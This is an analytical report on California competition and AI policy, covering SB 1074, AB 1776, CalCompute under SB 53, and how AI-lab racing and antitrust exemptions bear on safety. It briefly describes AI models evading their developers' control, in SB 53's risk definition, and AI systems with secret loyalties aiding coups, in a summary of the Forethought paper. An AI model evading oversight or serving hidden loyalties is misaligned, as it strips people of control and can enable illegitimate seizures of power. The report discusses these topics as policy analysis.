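In *Big Tech Influence Prevails Over Innovators, Advocates on Self-Preferencing* (2026), from the affiliate Economic Security California Action, Teri Olle cited Amazon's restrictions on merchants' prices, flights in Google search results and Apple's 30% app store fee. These examples had little to do with AI infrastructure.

SB 1074 passed the Judiciary Committee 8–1 but stalled on 20 April with a 3–3 vote in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, according to that committee's *Senate Committee Roll Calls* (2026). The Democratic chair, Christopher Cabaldon, joined two Republicans in voting no. Three other Democrats did not vote, which left the bill two votes short of a majority of the nine members. The committee agreed to allow another vote, and Wiener said he would try to revive the proposal.

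### AB 1776, the new law on single companies

The affiliate had more success with AB 1776, the COMPETE Act, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. California's main antitrust law, the Cartwright Act of 1907, had applied only when two or more companies acted together. From 1 January 2027, state law will also prohibit a single company from monopolising a market or trying to do so.

The law grew out of a three-year study by the California Law Revision Commission, which advises the legislature. The commission recommended rules for every industry and decided against special rules for technology companies. The California Chamber of Commerce cited that decision to oppose SB 1074 in *SB 1074 (Wiener) BASED Act* (2026), which called the bill an attempt to "legislate the design of technology platforms". But it also made weakening AB 1776, the general law, its top priority for the session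 and spent at least $1 million on advertisements, according to CalMatters (2026).

As introduced, the bill would have allowed anyone harmed by a monopoly to sue. The Senate Appropriations Committee removed that right in August, so only the state attorney general and district attorneys can bring cases. The amended bill passed the Senate 30–9 and the Assembly 55–15.

The change divided the bill's supporters, and CalMatters' *Newsom signs anti-monopoly bill after bruising legislative battle* (2026) reported that some of the biggest considered the result "a hollow victory". The American Economic Liberties Project, a former sponsor that had signed the 2023 letter on AI with ESP, switched to opposing the bill unless legislators amended it. In *COMPETE Act Passes California Legislature Stripped of Its Teeth* (2026), the group pointed out that private plaintiffs bring about 90% of federal antitrust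 cases. It warned that public prosecutors cannot recover damages for businesses, and that late changes to the state's unfair competition law could leave Californians worse off than before.

ESP's affiliate Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's 13 sponsors, continued to back it. In the group's *California Senate Votes to End a Century of Monopoly Impunity* (2026), Olle said the bill would give California its strongest tools against monopoly abuse in more than a century. Olle described the right to sue as "one enforcement mechanism".

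That understates the loss for small companies, because the start-up in the example could not sue its supplier under the new law and would have to persuade a prosecutor with a limited budget to do it. On the other hand, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been willing to take on large companies. Amazon argued in the state's existing case against it that the Cartwright Act did not cover what it had done alone. The new law closes that loophole for future conduct.

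AB 1776 may also reach AI infrastructure more easily than SB 1074 would have, because it is not limited to a certain kind of platform. In its guide *California Redefines "Monopolization"* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster expects prosecutors to look at self-preferencing and restrictions on technical access.

To win a case against the start-up's supplier, prosecutors would first have to show "substantial market power", which the law does not define. They would also need evidence of an anticompetitive purpose or an immediate anticompetitive effect. The supplier could answer that giving its own team priority made its products work better. Prosecutors could still win by proving that the supplier could have achieved the same benefit less restrictively, perhaps by reserving some chips for itself without delaying customers' orders.

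That test deals with the objection about lost efficiency better than a flat ban on favouritism would, since a company can defend integration that has real benefits. But the law treats federal rulings as "at most instructive", so companies will know little about its limits until California's courts have decided some cases.

### Investigations of the cloud providers

The Economic Security Project (ESP) uses the FTC's investigation of Microsoft's software on rival clouds to argue for interoperability rules. It cites a February 2026 Bloomberg Law report that the agency had intensified the investigation and was questioning competitors about cloud services and AI. The investigation was still open when ESP published its brief that April. If the FTC forced Microsoft to change its terms, business customers could move between clouds more easily, but AI developers would not necessarily get more chips.

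Britain's CMA completed a broader inquiry into cloud services in July 2025. It criticised the cost and difficulty of changing provider, and found that Microsoft's software licensing made it harder for Amazon and Google to compete. The inquiry imposed no remedies, but recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the regulator write rules for each company.

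The EU already has such rules for companies it designates as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. The Act's first fines, in 2025, were €500 million for Apple over its app store and €200 million for Meta over its use of personal data for advertising. The law can apply to cloud computing, but the European Commission did not include any cloud services in its original designations. In November 2025, it opened investigations into whether to add Amazon's and Microsoft's. It also began to examine whether the law's existing obligations suit cloud markets, a doubt that also applies to SB 1074.

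A separate European law, the Data Act, has required cloud providers to remove obstacles to switching since September 2025, and from January 2027 it will bar them from charging customers to switch. A European start-up in the same position would then pay less to leave its supplier, but it would still need to find another with 500 chips to rent.

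## Public computing, SB 53 and the relation to AI safety

Equal-treatment rules do little to help a start-up when no cloud provider has chips to spare, so ESP also wants government to supply computing power. Its main attempt at this is CalCompute, a public computing cluster included in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. As of May 2026, the California legislature had not funded even the planning for the cluster.

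### The case for a public option

In a January 2025 commentary for CalMatters, Natalie Foster called compute the highway system of AI and compared a public cluster with the Postal Service and public investment in broadband. Entrepreneurs who can't afford private prices would use the cluster, as would government agencies and researchers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would continue to rent out chips. Foster argued that the cluster would face no pressure to put commercial interests ahead of its users because it would not have to make a profit.

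The postal comparison fits better than the highway one, since the Postal Service works alongside private carriers. But neither comparison accounts for rationing. A chip that is training one model cannot train another, so someone has to decide who gets it. The Postal Service can promise to deliver to everyone, but a small public cluster would have to turn applicants away, which would give its managers some of the power over developers that ESP objects to cloud providers having.

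Universities have the clearest need for public computing. A 2024 *Washington Post* article, quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), reported that Stanford's language-processing group had 68 AI chips for all its work, while Meta was aiming for 350,000. Companies produced 32 significant machine learning models in 2022 and academics produced three. The case for start-ups is weaker. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) argues that public compute matters most for those who produce things they cannot easily sell, such as scientific knowledge, and that American start-ups may be able to rely on private investors.

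Government could also offer a public option for AI models. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, propose publicly run models as a baseline that private companies would have to match or beat. Their example is Apertus, which Swiss public institutions trained on an existing public supercomputer. They concede it doesn't seriously compete with the best commercial models on performance, but they rate it far higher on transparency and respect for copyright.

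### From SB 1047 to SB 53

CalCompute began as part of SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. ESP's affiliate Economic Security California Action announced the bill under the headline *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024), which mentions the cluster but not the safety rules. In the announcement, the affiliate also promised "fair and transparent pricing", which is close to the non-discrimination rule that ESP now favours. According to the UC CalCompute Coalition, an advocacy group that lists ESP as a partner, the safety rules covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Developers would have had to assess risks before release, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits every year.

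The bill passed both houses comfortably, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public "a false sense of security".

In April 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, contained only CalCompute and protection for whistleblowers. After a working group that Newsom had appointed published its recommendations in June, Wiener added rules on disclosure and incident reporting but did not restore the pricing rule.

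### What the law creates

The relevant section of SB 53, available from Counsel Stack, provides for a consortium of 14 unpaid members to design "a framework for the creation" of a computing cluster. SB 53 does not create the cluster itself. Eight members would come from research institutions and the technology field, three would represent labour organisations and three the public interest. Their report would have to estimate the cost, suggest sources of money and propose a way of choosing users. It is due by 1 January 2027, and the consortium dissolves once the legislature has it.

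SB 53 requires CalCompute to include "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform" and the staff to run it, and the consortium must try to place it within the University of California. But the section's last clause suspends all of this until the legislature appropriates money for it. The state therefore has to make two spending decisions, a small one for the plan and a much larger one for the cluster.

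In web pages archived in May 2026, the coalition reported that the legislature had appropriated no money for the consortium and that the state could not form it without funding. Newsom signed a $351.7 billion budget at the end of June. StateScoop's *Digital identity, IT modernization and procurement feature in California's new budget* (2026) lists the budget's main technology items without mentioning CalCompute, although such a summary could have left out a small sum for planning. The State of California's tracker, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report filed as of August. As of early December, the consortium has less than a month left and looks very unlikely to meet the deadline.

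A nonprofit that also calls itself CalCompute, and appears to be the same group as the coalition, has been trying to raise about $13,700 to help fund its own report. Its members may produce useful research, but the law makes state appointees responsible for writing the official report.

Supporters described SB 53 as if the CalCompute cluster already existed. The Economic Security Project (ESP) wrote in *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) that the law "creates CalCompute" and that the cluster "provides AI infrastructure for startups, researchers, and entrepreneurs". The Office of Senator Scott Wiener used almost the same words. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) was more accurate, referring to a consortium that would develop a framework. ESP's wording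 matters because the cluster is its clearest legislative achievement on AI infrastructure, but so far the law only authorizes a plan for it.

Public universities may establish public computing first, through their own projects. California's community colleges have asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026), and the University of California is considering something similar. It has also announced another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT.

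### How much a public cluster could do

The closest American model is Empire AI, a $400 million consortium of New York universities. In 2024, Microsoft spent that much on capital investments about every two days.

The main federal programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which gives researchers, teachers, nonprofits and some small businesses access to government supercomputers and donated commercial services. Nagar and Eaves put its capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 billion billion operations a second), or about that of 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They consider this too little even for the country's researchers.

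A cluster of that size would still be useful in California. It would have more than 70 times as many chips as Stanford's 68, and it could serve ten start-ups at once if each needed 500 chips, like the insurance start-up in the earlier example. At that example's price of $2.50 per chip per hour, renting 5,000 chips would cost about $110 million a year, or 0.03% of the state budget.

But it could not compete at the frontier. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. NAIRR's whole capacity would take about ten months to do that many, even running at its theoretical top speed with no other users, and real training runs are much less efficient. CalCompute would need a cluster many times larger to "dilute this concentrated market," as ESP claims it will.

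The chips in a larger cluster would also become outdated. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and has since released faster chips. If California took two years to plan, fund and install its cluster, this could happen soon after the cluster opened, and the legislature would have to keep paying for replacements. Renting newer chips from a cloud provider would avoid that problem, but it would send public money to the companies ESP wants to weaken, and the law requires an owned platform.

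If CalCompute were publicly owned, its users would not have to rely on Amazon, Google or Microsoft for cloud computing, but they would still depend on Nvidia and TSMC for chips. Cloud providers could still have some influence through donations, since SB 53 lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute, and Microsoft and Nvidia both donate resources to NAIRR. The consortium would at least have to describe any proposed deals with technology companies in its report.

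A modest cluster might help competition indirectly, because by running it the state would learn what chips cost to operate and how long users normally wait for them. Regulators would need that knowledge to judge whether a cloud provider was treating a rival fairly.

### Two agendas in one law

Most of SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons such as biological ones, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

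The heaviest duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing these risks, follow it and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report serious dangers or violations.

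Encode, an AI advocacy group founded by young people, and the Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53 with Economic Security California Action. The first two groups had backgrounds in AI safety and the third in economic policy. Anthropic also supported the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the concessions legislators made to reduce opposition. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and raised the revenue threshold above the original $100 million.

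Teri Olle of the California group has consistently presented safety and economic power as one problem. In 2024 Olle argued that AI built to serve the public, rather than "to achieve market dominance", would be a safeguard against corporate abuse. When Newsom signed SB 53, Olle said in ESP's release that technology executives had until then held "full control of AI" with "no guardrails to prevent widespread harm". In Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53, Demonstrating Government Action to Make AI Safe* (2025), Olle added that AI should benefit everyone, "not just a handful of tech corporations and their investors". On this view, a company that answers to nobody can both overcharge its customers and release a dangerous product, so the public needs power over it for both reasons.

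Whistleblower protection can appeal both to people worried about corporate power and to those worried about a runaway model. The sponsors told legislators that employees would probably be the first to know about a dangerous product, but that confidentiality agreements could keep them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower protections would not apply where a company's conduct is legal, and much of it may be, because few laws cover AI.

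However, the protection covers an engineer who reports that a model could help to make a biological weapon, but not one who reports that managers are delaying a rival's chips. The disclosure rules also don't cover customers' access to compute. Nearly everything in SB 53 that deals with market power is therefore in the CalCompute section. The safety rules have been in force since January 2026, but CalCompute, the part closest to ESP's original argument, has been delayed by a lack of funding.

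SB 53 avoids one common conflict between safety rules and competition. Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, so regulation can protect large ones from competitors. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so they would not fall on the start-up ESP describes.

### Concentrated power as a safety risk

Some safety researchers now treat concentrated power as a danger in its own right. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders, and that advanced AI could do much of their work instead. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to the most powerful models. Sanders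 and Schneier go further and call the concentration of power, wealth and control the most urgent risk from AI.

This work gives ESP a better safety argument than any in its own papers. If exclusive access is dangerous, several developers checking one another are safer than one, and it helps for outside researchers to have their own compute so they can test models without a company's permission. But ESP mostly writes about prices, wages and access to markets, while the Forethought paper is about the overthrow of governments. A market with four strong developers might satisfy an antitrust lawyer and still leave each of them with capabilities that nobody outside can match. Public ownership doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a government could also misuse an AI system that only it controlled.

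### Why more competitors could mean less caution

The opposite worry is that competition makes developers careless. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice*, first released in 2013. Several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a precaution level from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability level minus its precaution level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's precaution level.

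Suppose Lab A has a capability of 0.8 and Lab B has 0.6, both know this, and each considers losing to the other as bad as a disaster. B loses nothing by dropping all its precautions, which gives it a score of 0.6. To stay ahead, A can then take precautions of only about 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If a third lab joins with a capability of 0.75, A's lead shrinks to 0.05 and the chance of disaster rises to 95%.

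When capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the same assumptions give an average chance of disaster of two-thirds with two teams and five-sixths with five. Less hostility between labs lowers the risk. If each lab considered losing to a rival only half as bad as a disaster, B would prefer a fairly careful A to win, and A could double its precautions to 0.4.

Extra teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. The paper's least intuitive result is that the race usually becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about each other's capabilities, so transparency can increase the danger. This is less of a concern with SB 53, because the law mainly makes companies disclose how they manage risk, and they already advertise what their models can do.

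The model leaves out courts, regulators and customers who avoid unsafe products. It also assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas AI companies release new systems every few months. It is more useful for explaining why a developer might cut corners than for predicting what number of developers would be safest.

Applied to ESP's proposals, it suggests that the conflict depends on scale. A cluster the size of NAIRR would add researchers without adding a competitor at the frontier, so it would barely affect the race. A public cluster large enough to challenge the leading companies, or a rule giving every developer equal access to chips, could bring new competitors into the race. ESP's 2026 brief does not discuss this trade-off.

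### The dispute over an antitrust exemption

In 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue that antitrust law stood in the way of safety. Anthropic's Dario Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, and OpenAI called for international technical standards nine days later (Mills 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). A much narrower bill, which Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July, would protect companies that share information about threats.

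The companies' case follows from the racing model. A developer that slows down alone may let a less careful rival take the lead, while an agreement would let all of them take more time. But under antitrust law, an agreement among competitors to hold back products is suspect, whatever their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to protect public safety.

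In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) give the antimonopoly reply, calling the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposing a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides "real leadership". Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement to slow down would also protect the leading companies. Those companies could spend less on competing, keep their prices up and decide among themselves when a newcomer's model was too dangerous to release.

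The Trump administration reached a similar view from a different starting point when it called the request "moat-digging". FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company could consistently want binding rules and still need permission to cooperate until they arrive. But the exemption would benefit the companies even if the rules never came.

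Companies may not need an antitrust exemption for most safety work. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes give them more room to coordinate than the debate suggests. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. That would suit an agreement to share test results or warnings about attacks, which does little to limit competition, but would be much less suitable for a joint decision to delay new models.

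A private agreement would also be hard to keep. If Labs A and B both promised full precautions, B could secretly reduce its own by a little more than 0.2 and win the race. Someone would have to inspect both labs, and a public regulator could do so without giving competitors a reason to meet and discuss release dates. One of the Chamber's experts preferred that approach, with rules set in advance for every major developer. SB 53 does not go that far, because it requires companies to publish their safety plans but sets no minimum standard for them.
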